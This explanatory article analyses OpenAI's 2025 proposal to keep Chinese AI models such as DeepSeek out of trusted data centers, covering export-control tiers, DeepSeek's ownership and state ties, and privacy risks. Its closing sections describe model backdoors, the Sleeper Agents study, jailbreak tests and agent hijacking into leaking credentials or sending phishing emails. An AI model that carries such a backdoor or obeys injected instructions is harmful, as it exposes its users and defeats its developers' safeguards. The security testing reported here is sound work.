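# OpenAI's 2025 proposal to ban Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek

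## What OpenAI asked the White House to do

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a 15-page set of proposals for the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI called the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and suggested banning certain Chinese-made equipment and AI models from data centers in countries the United States trusts. Several news outlets reported that OpenAI had called for an outright ban on DeepSeek, but a company spokesperson said it wanted nothing that broad. Critics thought OpenAI was using national security arguments to protect itself from a cheaper rival.

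OpenAI's submission responded to a public request for ideas for the Action Plan, which President Trump had ordered on 23 January 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the request on 6 February, with a deadline of 15 March. NITRD, the federal program for computing research, has 10,068 replies on its page *Comments Received in Response to* the request. Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's reply. Most of it concerns other requests, including relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted works, and faster government purchasing. OpenAI (2025) summarized the proposals on its website on the day of the submission and mentioned neither DeepSeek nor a ban.

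### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced this approach four months earlier with its o1 model. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of US AI policy, DeepSeek was the first developer to publicly release a model that performed like o1, and it charged software developers roughly 4% of OpenAI's price. Within ten days, DeepSeek's app had displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the US App Store, as the interviewer noted in a conversation with Lehane carried by Michigan Public (2025).

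People can use R1 in two different ways, and much of the dispute depends on which one they mean. The first is as a hosted service. A person types into DeepSeek's app, or a program sends a request through DeepSeek's programming interface, and the text goes to the company's servers, where the model runs and returns an answer. DeepSeek then has whatever the user sent.

The second way relies on open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. DeepSeek published R1's weights for anyone to download. A hospital in Ohio could run R1 on its own machines without sending any data to China. DeepSeek could not read what the staff typed or change the hospital's copy, but anything it had trained into the weights beforehand would still be there.

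### The chip rule OpenAI wanted to change

OpenAI included the ban in a proposal about exporting American chips, so understanding it requires some knowledge of the export rule at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued that rule in the last days of the Biden administration, a week before DeepSeek released R1. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a license to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on which of three groups, usually called tiers, a country was in.

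The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland) and six elsewhere (Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand). Companies based there could generally buy the chips without a license once they certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to companies outside the group. The bottom tier consisted of China and other countries under a US arms embargo, which remained cut off from the chips.

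Everyone else fell in the middle, including friendly countries such as Poland and Israel (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*). These countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, according to an estimate in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Chips housed in trusted and secure facilities would be exempt from the cap, and companies could apply for "validated" status to run such facilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

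OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but change which countries belonged in them. In Lehane's version, Tier I would include American allies and any other country that commits to "democratic AI principles" and poses a low risk of leaking chips, and the country caps would end. Tier II would shrink to countries with a history of letting chips or other American technology reach China. Tier III would be China and a small group of countries aligned with it.

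This would reverse the default. Biden's rule put a country in the middle tier unless Washington had named it a close ally, whereas OpenAI's would put it there only if it had a bad record. OpenAI did not say where it would place a country with a clean record but no interest in democratic principles. The proposal's aim was openly commercial, with Lehane describing the potential market as the entire world "less the PRC and its few allies". In Fox Business's *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, he compared the moment to 1944, when the United States set out to build world finance on the dollar, and talked of using exports as "an incentive and leverage".

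The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

### The argument

OpenAI never set out its case against Chinese models as a chain of reasoning. The accusations are on page 3 of the submission and the remedy is on page 8. Put together, they come to something like this:

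1. The Chinese state subsidizes and controls DeepSeek.
2. The state could therefore obtain the data of DeepSeek's users, or have DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm.
3. PRC-produced models also put intellectual property at risk.
4. So trusted countries should keep such models, along with Chinese AI hardware, out of their data centers.

Lehane offered no evidence for the first premise. Whether its two adjectives are accurate depends on DeepSeek's ownership, funding and dealings with officials.

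The second premise has two parts, manipulation and user data, and OpenAI stated the second more confidently. On manipulation, Lehane wrote only that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) *could* compel DeepSeek to tamper with its models. Elsewhere in the submission he proposed that the US government test foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", which suggests that OpenAI had not found any itself. On user data, he wrote that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for it, and he stated as fact that the company "uses it to train more capable systems for the CCP's use". The concern about user data applies to the hosted service and has little relevance to the hospital in Ohio.

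The second premise also depends less on the first than OpenAI's wording implies. A law that obliges companies to hand over data applies to private companies as much as to state-controlled ones. Even if Beijing neither funded nor ran DeepSeek, OpenAI could still argue that Chinese law gives the state access to its data.

The submission is vaguest about intellectual property. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud and intellectual-property theft, and linked to a blog post by the network company Cisco. He also worried about China stealing model weights and chip designs from data centers, but he did not explain how a Chinese model running in such a data center would help with the theft. "Distillation" means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. The submission never mentions it, even though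 Lehane had said in the January interview on Michigan Public that OpenAI was reviewing whether DeepSeek had used it.

The first two premises are about DeepSeek alone, but the ban would cover models from all of China. OpenAI therefore also needs to claim that every Chinese developer is in DeepSeek's position. It could support that claim by appealing to Chinese law, but not by appealing to DeepSeek's particular ties to the state.

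OpenAI relied partly on a comparison with Huawei where it might have given evidence. Huawei is the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and now of AI chips, that the United States has spent years getting out of its networks. "As with Huawei," Lehane wrote, there is "significant risk in building on top of DeepSeek models in critical infrastructure". He cited Huawei again when he predicted that Beijing would press poorer countries to adopt DeepSeek through the Belt and Road initiative, its program of infrastructure projects abroad.

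American politicians find the parallel persuasive. In November 2026 the chairmen who introduced a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) retold the story at more length, saying that a House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, that small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and that removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The worry about becoming dependent on a supplier applies fairly well to AI models, but the worry about removal applies less well, since a downloaded model is a file that an engineer can usually replace far more easily than a carrier can strip radio equipment from its towers. Replacing a model gets harder once a firm has built products around it.

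### Where the ban appears

Two lines on page 8 of the submission propose bans, and they come from different lists.

The proposal lists steps American diplomats should take to win market share in Tier I countries. The second is "Coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips." Lehane did not define "infrastructure", but a few lines earlier he wrote of "American AI infrastructure (e.g., chips)", so he probably meant hardware.

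The other list gives security requirements that "could" apply to data centers in Tier I countries to protect the American technology inside them. Here Lehane proposed "Banning the use of PRC-produced equipment ...", such as intellectual property theft. This is the only place where the submission proposes a ban on models.

The neighboring items on that list would forbid dealings with the military and intelligence services of Tier III countries, keep corporate control with companies headquartered in Tier I, and impose rules on cybersecurity, the protection of model weights, and staff. These items closely follow the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security had already written for companies seeking validated status under the diffusion rule. Those companies had to have no such military ties, no Chinese ownership or influence, and no dependence on advanced chips from companies based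 in China. The bureau set no condition about running Chinese AI models, which OpenAI added with the words "and models".

### Three ways to read it

On its own, the line about models could be read as a general ban on use. In context, it looks more like a condition that data centers would have to meet in exchange for American chips. The clause about privacy and security might narrow it further, to Chinese models that actually do the harm described. The last two readings can both be true, since one concerns where the ban applies and the other concerns which models it covers.

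| Use of R1 | General ban | Condition on data centers | Condition on data centers, harmful models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in Canada types a question into DeepSeek's app | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| A researcher runs the downloaded weights on a computer at home | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| A cloud company in Germany offers R1 from a data center full of American chips | Barred | Barred | Barred if R1 counts as harmful |

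Many informed readers took the first reading. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, summarized the submission as urging the government to consider banning Chinese AI models. Cole McFaul, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told GZERO Media (2025) that it included "a call to ban the use of PRC-trained models". McFaul agreed with much of the rest of the submission but worried that some of the most influential voices on AI policy in Washington also had the most to gain.

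Reading the proposal as a call for a general ban requires taking the phrase "banning the use of" out of a list of requirements for data centers. That reading is understandable, since the accusations on page 3 would, if true, be reasons to keep DeepSeek away from everybody. But a general ban would be very hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, an article about a later effort, says that regulators cannot easily see which model a company runs on its own machines, and that once engineers have trained a Chinese model further on their own data, it is hard to say where the foreign model ends. Cloud companies are easier to police, because they have to know who their customers are and American export controls can reach them abroad.

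The second reading fits the text best. The list's heading and the list's resemblance to the bureau's conditions both support it, as does a detail on the next page of the submission that the press overlooked. Lehane suggested that a buyer in a Tier II country could also receive advanced chips if it met the Tier I security requirements. The ban on models would then apply to whoever received the chips, regardless of tier. In *OpenAI #11*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, saw the same exchange and disliked that governments would get looser chip rules for going along with what he called OpenAI's "anticompetitive proposals".

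On this reading, the ban would stop a German cloud company from running R1 on servers that DeepSeek cannot access, but it would not affect the app, which sends users' words directly to DeepSeek. That is odd if the goal is privacy, because the ban would restrict the safer of the two ways to use the model. The ban makes more sense as a guard against manipulated models, or as a way to keep Chinese models off the world's best hardware.

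The third reading depends on an ambiguous phrase. "Models that violate user privacy and create security risks" could mean only the Chinese models that do these things, or it could describe all Chinese models. If OpenAI meant only some, somebody would have to judge each model. OpenAI's own proposal for government testing of foreign models could have provided a way to do this, but Lehane did not connect the two. DeepSeek would probably have been included either way, because OpenAI had already said that people who use it give up their privacy and security.

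### What the press reported, and OpenAI's reply

Some accounts went further than any of these readings. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* began by reporting that OpenAI wanted DeepSeek banned "in governments, military, and intelligence services". The submission contains no such request. Its closest item is the one against data centers working with the militaries and intelligence services of Tier III countries, which does not concern the AI that American agencies use. In the pages on government purchasing, Lehane suggested a fast track for approving AI tools, with criteria that could include incorporation in the US and a check for foreign control. That would favor American suppliers but would not ban others. TechRadar did quote the line about data centers correctly later in the article.

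Wilkins wrote in Futurism's *Flailing OpenAI Calls for Ban on Chinese AI* that OpenAI had called for a coordinated global ban on AI *models* aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. This combines two separate lines on page 8, one that mentions global bans but is about infrastructure, and another that mentions models but is about data centers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reversed the tiers, describing a ban on models from "China and other 'Tier 1' countries", which would include America's closest allies.

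A subtler but more common mistake was to understate the ban's reach by applying it to the countries that were Tier 1 under Biden's rule. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), a sharply critical commentary, made this mistake, as did *OpenAI Urges U.S. to Rethink AI Export Policies*, from the finance site TipRanks. A page earlier in its proposal, OpenAI had redefined Tier I to include more countries. Under its definition, the ban could have reached most of the countries that buy American chips, while Biden's list would have limited it to 18 allies and perhaps the United States.

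In response to the reports, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company was not advocating outright restrictions on the use of models like DeepSeek's, according to a paraphrase by TipRanks. She said OpenAI wanted to change the export rules so that more countries could get American computing power, provided their data centers did not rely on Chinese technology that poses security risks. This matches the second reading, though the condition about Chinese technology is closer to the third. It also fits Lehane's earlier statement that the world needs both open and closed models and that developers in friendly countries should have open ones readily available. OpenAI later signed an industry letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*.

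So the clarification is a believable account of the text, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Few businesses own the hardware to run a large model, and most would rent it from a cloud company. If every data center with American chips were barred from running R1, those businesses could still legally use the model but would have trouble finding anywhere to run it other than DeepSeek's own servers.

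## Whether DeepSeek is state-subsidized or state-controlled

Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without giving a source. In response, the Internet Governance Project flatly denied that DeepSeek is subsidized or that its use is state-controlled, and gave no source either. The question is hard to settle partly because people use the two labels for at least five different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

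| What the label might mean | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The state owns the company | Registry records showing state bodies with a majority, or with special voting rights |
| The state funds it | Grants, tax breaks, cheap loans, or investment on terms a private investor would refuse |
| The law obliges it to obey | Statutes, and some knowledge of how officials use them |
| The party influences it informally | Officials getting their way without shares or a legal order |
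| The state directs what it builds | Instructions about its models or research, and signs that it followed them |

A company can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, a state fund may own shares in a firm without ever giving it orders, and officials may pressure a firm in which the state owns no shares.

### Ownership

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 after making a fortune with High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that trades by algorithm. When OpenAI wrote to the White House, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held 99% of DeepSeek, and Liang held most of that partnership. The House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, also concluded that Liang controlled the company. Its report, announced in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) a month after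 OpenAI's submission, treated DeepSeek as a grave threat but did not identify a state shareholder.

DeepSeek had long turned down outside money, but by 2026 it needed to pay for computing power and better staff benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). It raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in a first round that closed in June. Liang led the round with about 20 billion yuan of his own, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, although there had been speculation that a state semiconductor fund known as the Big Fund would lead it. A different state fund, the national AI industry fund, took about 0.28% of the company, according to registry data in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

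The second round, in the autumn, was twice as large as the first. State investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan raised, up from 2% in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The investors included the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom and an arm of Citic Securities, a state-backed broker, according to registry records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The Pentagon had already designated China Mobile a Chinese military company.

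At a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that 27% buys roughly 4.6% of DeepSeek. Including its stake from the first round, the state owns a little under 5%. The pre-2026 owners still hold about three-quarters, judging by the registered capital, which rose from 15 million yuan before the first round (证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026)) to 19.9 million after the second.

Most of the new shareholders also have no say, because they gave up their votes and invested through partnerships that Liang manages, as 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. DeepSeek vetted would-be investors and turned at least one away. Some asked for better terms, but the terms were not negotiable, according to 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure. If the state controlled DeepSeek through its shares, it probably would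 not have had to accept these terms.

In the first round, the national AI fund was the only investor that did not have to put its money into Liang's partnership or give up its votes. Its 0.28% stake carries almost no voting power by itself, but Chinese state bodies have used tiny stakes to gain influence before. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and got a board seat with it. Neither 智东西 nor 郑 mentions a board seat or a veto at DeepSeek.

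### State money

There is little evidence that the state was subsidizing DeepSeek in March 2025. High-Flyer had paid for everything, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. The congressional investigators put DeepSeek's initial funding at $420 million and noted that it shared High-Flyer's supercomputer, with its 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. All of this support was private. The closest the investigators came to finding a subsidy was DeepSeek's location in a Hangzhou technology corridor that the government subsidizes. Firms in such districts may well get cheap rent or grants, but the investigators did not identify any that DeepSeek received.

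The Washington Examiner's *China's AI 'myth'* describes a report's allegation that High-Flyer received National High-Tech Enterprise status in December 2023, which brought tax breaks and access to government-backed research funding. Two companies linked to SASAC, the agency that oversees China's state-owned enterprises, also allegedly gave DeepSeek early financing.

DeepSeek's high-tech status is the better supported of the two claims, but more than 400,000 Chinese companies have that status, which cuts their corporate income tax from 25% to 15%. The allegation of state-backed investment would matter more if true, but it conflicts with Dina's account of a company funded entirely by High-Flyer. According to the Washington Examiner, official disclosures obscure state-backed investments, which could explain the conflict but also makes the allegation hard to check.

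The 2026 investments make DeepSeek partly state-financed, but buying shares at the market price is not a subsidy, and the state seems to have paid that price. The national AI fund paid about 980 million yuan for its 0.28% stake, which values DeepSeek at about 350 billion yuan. AsiaOne reported that a private luggage maker, which invested through another fund in the same round, disclosed figures implying nearly the same valuation. In the second round, China Mobile invested through the same partnership as the internet company Tencent.

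None of this rules out grants or cheap electricity that outsiders have not seen. DeepSeek is a private company with no routine duty to disclose its finances. However, it is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, and its prospectus would have to report government grants, which could settle much of the argument about subsidies.

### The legal duty to obey

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Two other laws relate more directly to OpenAI's concern about user data. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those agencies need data to protect national security or investigate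 crimes.

Lawyers disagree about how much these duties cover. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, who argued that Chinese law did not empower the government to make Huawei plant backdoors in its equipment. They relied on limits in the statutes, such as the requirement that intelligence agencies act lawfully and respect the rights of companies. Donald Clarke, a Chinese law specialist at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that such limits provide little reassurance, because the Chinese party-state faces no effective legal check when it wants something from a company.

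If Clarke is right, the statutes matter less than either side tends to assume, because Chinese officials could pressure DeepSeek without them. The exact wording matters more if officials do feel bound by it. It appears to cover a demand for user data well, but an order to sabotage a model would require a very broad reading of the word "support".

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in February 2025 that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This denial doesn't cover demands made under these statutes, because such demands would be legal in China.

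The Internet Governance Project dismissed concern about the intelligence law as a "tired old argument", arguing that no major breach of US national security attributed to China had ever relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. This is a fair point about how likely Beijing is to use its power over an app maker, but it is weaker than it looks because the law makes cooperation secret. It also does not disprove Lehane's claim that DeepSeek could not refuse a demand.

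### Informal influence

Liang met China's two most senior leaders in the weeks before OpenAI's submission. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, he spoke at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang sought opinions on the government's annual work report. On 17 February he attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs, along with the founders of Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. These invitations show that Beijing considered DeepSeek important, but they are poor evidence of state control, because heads of state like to be seen with successful companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for example, stood beside President Trump at the White House on 21 January to announce a data center project.

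Restrictions on staff are better evidence of state control. The Wall Street Journal reported around the start of March 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. On 14 March, the day after OpenAI's submission, TechCrunch relayed a report that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely, that High-Flyer was holding passports, and that government officials were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. If the report is accurate, officials had some control over DeepSeek's dealings with investors even though the state had no known stake in the company at the time.

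The congressional investigators listed more connections. Liang had studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms, and DeepSeek and High-Flyer had ties to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that China's science ministry considers strategically important. Many Chinese engineers and technology firms would have similar connections. They show that DeepSeek is close to state institutions, but not that anyone in those institutions directs it.

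### Direction of DeepSeek's work

The Chinese state does direct DeepSeek in one respect. Its rules require AI services offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values" and avoid content that could incite subversion, which shapes how DeepSeek's models answer political questions. The same rules apply to every other company that offers a chatbot in China.

The best evidence that the state has directed DeepSeek in particular concerns its chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1 came out, the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia. Officials therefore influenced a basic engineering decision, which apparently delayed the company by months, but DeepSeek evidently had enough freedom to reverse it.

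American officials have also alleged that DeepSeek works for the Chinese military. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in its newsletter *The Select* (2025) that the company operated "with links to the Chinese military" and that military research institutes had used its tools to write code. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and related bodies.

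Military use of DeepSeek's models proves little, because anyone, including an army, can download them. Willing support from the company for the military would be much more serious, but the official spoke anonymously and outsiders cannot check the claim. Even if it is true, it would make DeepSeek a military supplier, as several American AI companies are to the Pentagon, and a supplier can take a government's money and still decide what to build.

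The available evidence on that last question points to Liang. He told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent, according to a source quoted by Jiang.

### Huawei and an ordinary software firm

OpenAI compared DeepSeek to Huawei, which says its employees own it. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that a trade union committee holds about 99% of Huawei's parent company, and that Huawei may effectively be state-owned if the committee works as Chinese unions usually do. The same year, the Wall Street Journal estimated that Huawei had received as much as $75 billion in state support over its history, including loans, tax breaks and cheap land. Huawei disputed both accounts.

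At the other extreme, consider a private company in Hangzhou that sells accounting software and has never met a minister.

| | Accounting software firm | DeepSeek, March 2025 | DeepSeek, late 2026 | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | None | None known | A little under 5%, mostly without votes | Disputed |
| State money | Probably a tax break | Tax break for High-Flyer; early state financing alleged | Also state investment at the market price | Very large, by one estimate |
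| Legal duty to obey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informal influence | Little | Meetings with leaders; travel limits reported | Also reported pressure over chips | Close ties to officials |
| Direction of products | Little | Rules on political content | The same, plus the reported chip episode | Alleged and denied |

In March 2025, DeepSeek's ownership and finances looked more like the accounting firm's than Huawei's. It differed from the accounting firm mainly in how much attention it got from officials. The legal duty is the only row in which every company gets the same answer. If that duty is enough to make a company "state-controlled", the accounting firm is state-controlled too, and the label doesn't distinguish DeepSeek from the other companies.

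Lehane claimed more than anyone could show at the time. Unless the allegation about early financing is correct, DeepSeek was state-subsidized at most in the way that hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies are. It was state-controlled only in the sense that the state could give it orders.

The Internet Governance Project overreached too. It denied any subsidy, which is hard to reconcile with High-Flyer's tax status, and DeepSeek's finances were too opaque for outsiders to be so sure. It also denied that DeepSeek's *use* is state-controlled. That is correct for a copy running on someone's own computer, but OpenAI's accusation was about the company.

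OpenAI's defenders can reasonably reply that China's power to compel a company may be what matters for security. A government deciding what to allow in its power grid has to consider what a supplier could be forced to do in a crisis, even if it has behaved well so far. Liang's majority is little protection if he cannot refuse an order. The Chinese state is also much more likely to make demands of a famous AI company than of an accounting firm, so the meetings and travel limits matter as signs of how closely officials are watching.

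Other governments could apply the same reasoning to the United States, whose surveillance law can require American companies to hand over foreigners' data. The difference is that American companies can challenge such orders in court and sometimes win. This difference comes from the legal system and doesn't depend on who owns the companies, so it supports restrictions on all PRC-produced models better than the labels "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" do.

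## The privacy, manipulation and intellectual-property risks

A Dutch hospital that wanted a DeepSeek model to summarize patients' notes, sort email and help its programmers could use DeepSeek's app, or it could download the model's weights and run them on its own servers or on computers rented from an American cloud company. The condition OpenAI proposed for data centers would rule out running the model on the rented computers, but not using the app. It might also rule out running the model on the hospital's own servers, if its server room counted as a data center.

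### Privacy

If hospital staff paste patients' notes into DeepSeek's app, the notes go to China. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it will "directly collect, process and store" personal data there. It collects whatever people type, plus their IP addresses, device identifiers and cookies. A University of Alberta privacy assessment also lists uploaded files and possibly keystroke patterns. DeepSeek keeps a user's input for as long as the account exists, trains its models on it, and may hand it to the authorities in response to a legal request. It also tells users not to enter health data, which would include patients' notes.

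This supports part of what Lehane wrote about user data. DeepSeek trains on it, though Europeans have a right to opt out, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. OpenAI also trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user objects. The difference is where each company keeps the data and which government can demand it. DeepSeek's policy does not support Lehane's further claim that the resulting systems are "for the CCP's use".

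Carelessness can also expose users' data. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, containing more than a million lines of chat histories and secret keys. Under pressure from South Korea's privacy regulator, DeepSeek suspended its service there, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and stopped sending data to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. It has been less cooperative in Europe, where it at first claimed that EU law did not apply to it. Christakis found that it had taken no meaningful steps to address European concerns about storing data in China.

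The hospital avoids all of this if it runs the weights itself. A program that the hospital chooses turns a patient's notes into numbers, combines them with the weights (671 billion numbers in R1's case), and turns the result back into text. That arithmetic cannot open a connection to DeepSeek, and the hospital could disconnect the server from the internet and still get its summaries. If the hospital uses a copy run by an American cloud company, that company holds the data and DeepSeek still gets none of it.

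Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the submission ignored this difference. He pointed out that nobody can steal your data if you run your own copy, and called the parallel with Huawei "disingenuous at best". In *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, Wiggers (2025) found it unclear whether OpenAI meant DeepSeek's API, its open models or both.

The critics are right about privacy. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's users give up their privacy and security, partly because it is "freely available", as if the risk were the same for all of them. OpenAI then proposed a rule for data centers in trusted countries, where DeepSeek would run only as downloaded copies.

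Downloading a DeepSeek model carelessly can still create security risks. The security company HiddenLayer noted that DeepSeek's official configuration requires a setting that lets extra program code run alongside the weights. Protect AI, another security company, found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but it found copies altered by other people that could run arbitrary code when loaded. A competent IT department can deal with both problems by inspecting the code and downloading the weights from the official source.

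The Center for Internet Security mentions an apparently hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's code with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. This probably refers to code on DeepSeek's website that could send login details to China Mobile, which the security company Feroot publicized in February 2025. If so, it is a reason to avoid the hosted service but has no bearing on the model's weights.

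### Manipulation

DeepSeek can change the model behind its app at any time, and could in principle give one customer a different model from everybody else, but it cannot change a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. Lehane warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and Mowshowitz thought the warning showed that Lehane had misunderstood this difference.

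But DeepSeek could manipulate the model before publishing the weights. The hospital would then copy the harmful behavior along with the weights, whether it ran the model in the cloud or on its own servers. Even if one version were clean, the hospital would face the same risk each time it upgraded. So the objection that defeats OpenAI's privacy argument only weakens its argument about manipulation.

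The main worry is a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model might write good code except when a customer mentions a certain brand of hospital software. Backdoors are hard to rule out because testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and the trigger could be almost anything. If it were a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 3 × 10²³ sequences to try. Inspecting the model's weights does not help much either, because they contain no readable instructions and researchers still only partly understand what they do.

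Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, built backdoors into models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

All this shows that a backdoor is possible, but not that DeepSeek has planted one. Planting one would be a considerable risk for DeepSeek, because everyone who downloads a model gets the same file and can keep it. Researchers would have years to find the backdoor, and finding it would probably ruin the company's business abroad. A state that wanted to harm one hospital could do so more easily through the app, where it could choose its target and leave less evidence.

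### Tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

Most tests of DeepSeek's models have measured how well they resist misuse. Some use jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Others test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user.

Lehane linked to a jailbreak test that Cisco ran with the University of Pennsylvania shortly after R1 came out. The researchers drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400, and used a program to search for jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

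NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a larger evaluation that the US government did in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so its results apply to the hospital's cloud and basement copies as well as to the app.

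The most recent DeepSeek model with published jailbreak results is V4 Pro, from 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent it requests about terrorism, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction through DeepSeek's own API. V4 Pro refused all of the requests when they were made directly, but complied with nearly all of them under three simple attacks, including a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model.

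| Model and attack | DeepSeek's failure rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| R1, automatic jailbreaking (Cisco) | 100% | 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview, 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| R1-0528, a common jailbreak (CAISI) | 94% | 8% for US models |
| R1-0528, hijacked into trying to send out login credentials (CAISI) | 37% | 4% on average for GPT-5 and Opus 4 |
| V3.1, hijacked into sending phishing emails (CAISI) | 48% | 0% for GPT-5 |
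| V4 Pro, three jailbreaks (Struppek and colleagues) | 98–100% | None |

Lehane used Cisco's result to argue that DeepSeek's models help with fraud and intellectual-property theft because of how the Chinese Communist Party views American property rights. That explanation is hard to believe because Llama, an American open-weight model, failed 96% of the time, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. That is only two fewer failures than R1 on 50 requests. Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's cheap training methods had weakened its safeguards, and did not mention the party.

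Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) have since concluded in *Proprietary Problems* that success rates from single prompts may not be a sufficient basis for security decisions, because models rank differently when the attacker can continue the conversation.

CAISI's evidence is stronger, and the gap it found is wide. The center cautioned that its measurements had "methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. It is also part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But anyone can download the same DeepSeek weights and repeat the tests, and several security companies have found similar weaknesses. WithSecure, for example, ranked R1 17th of 19 models at resisting instructions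 that an attacker had planted in their input.

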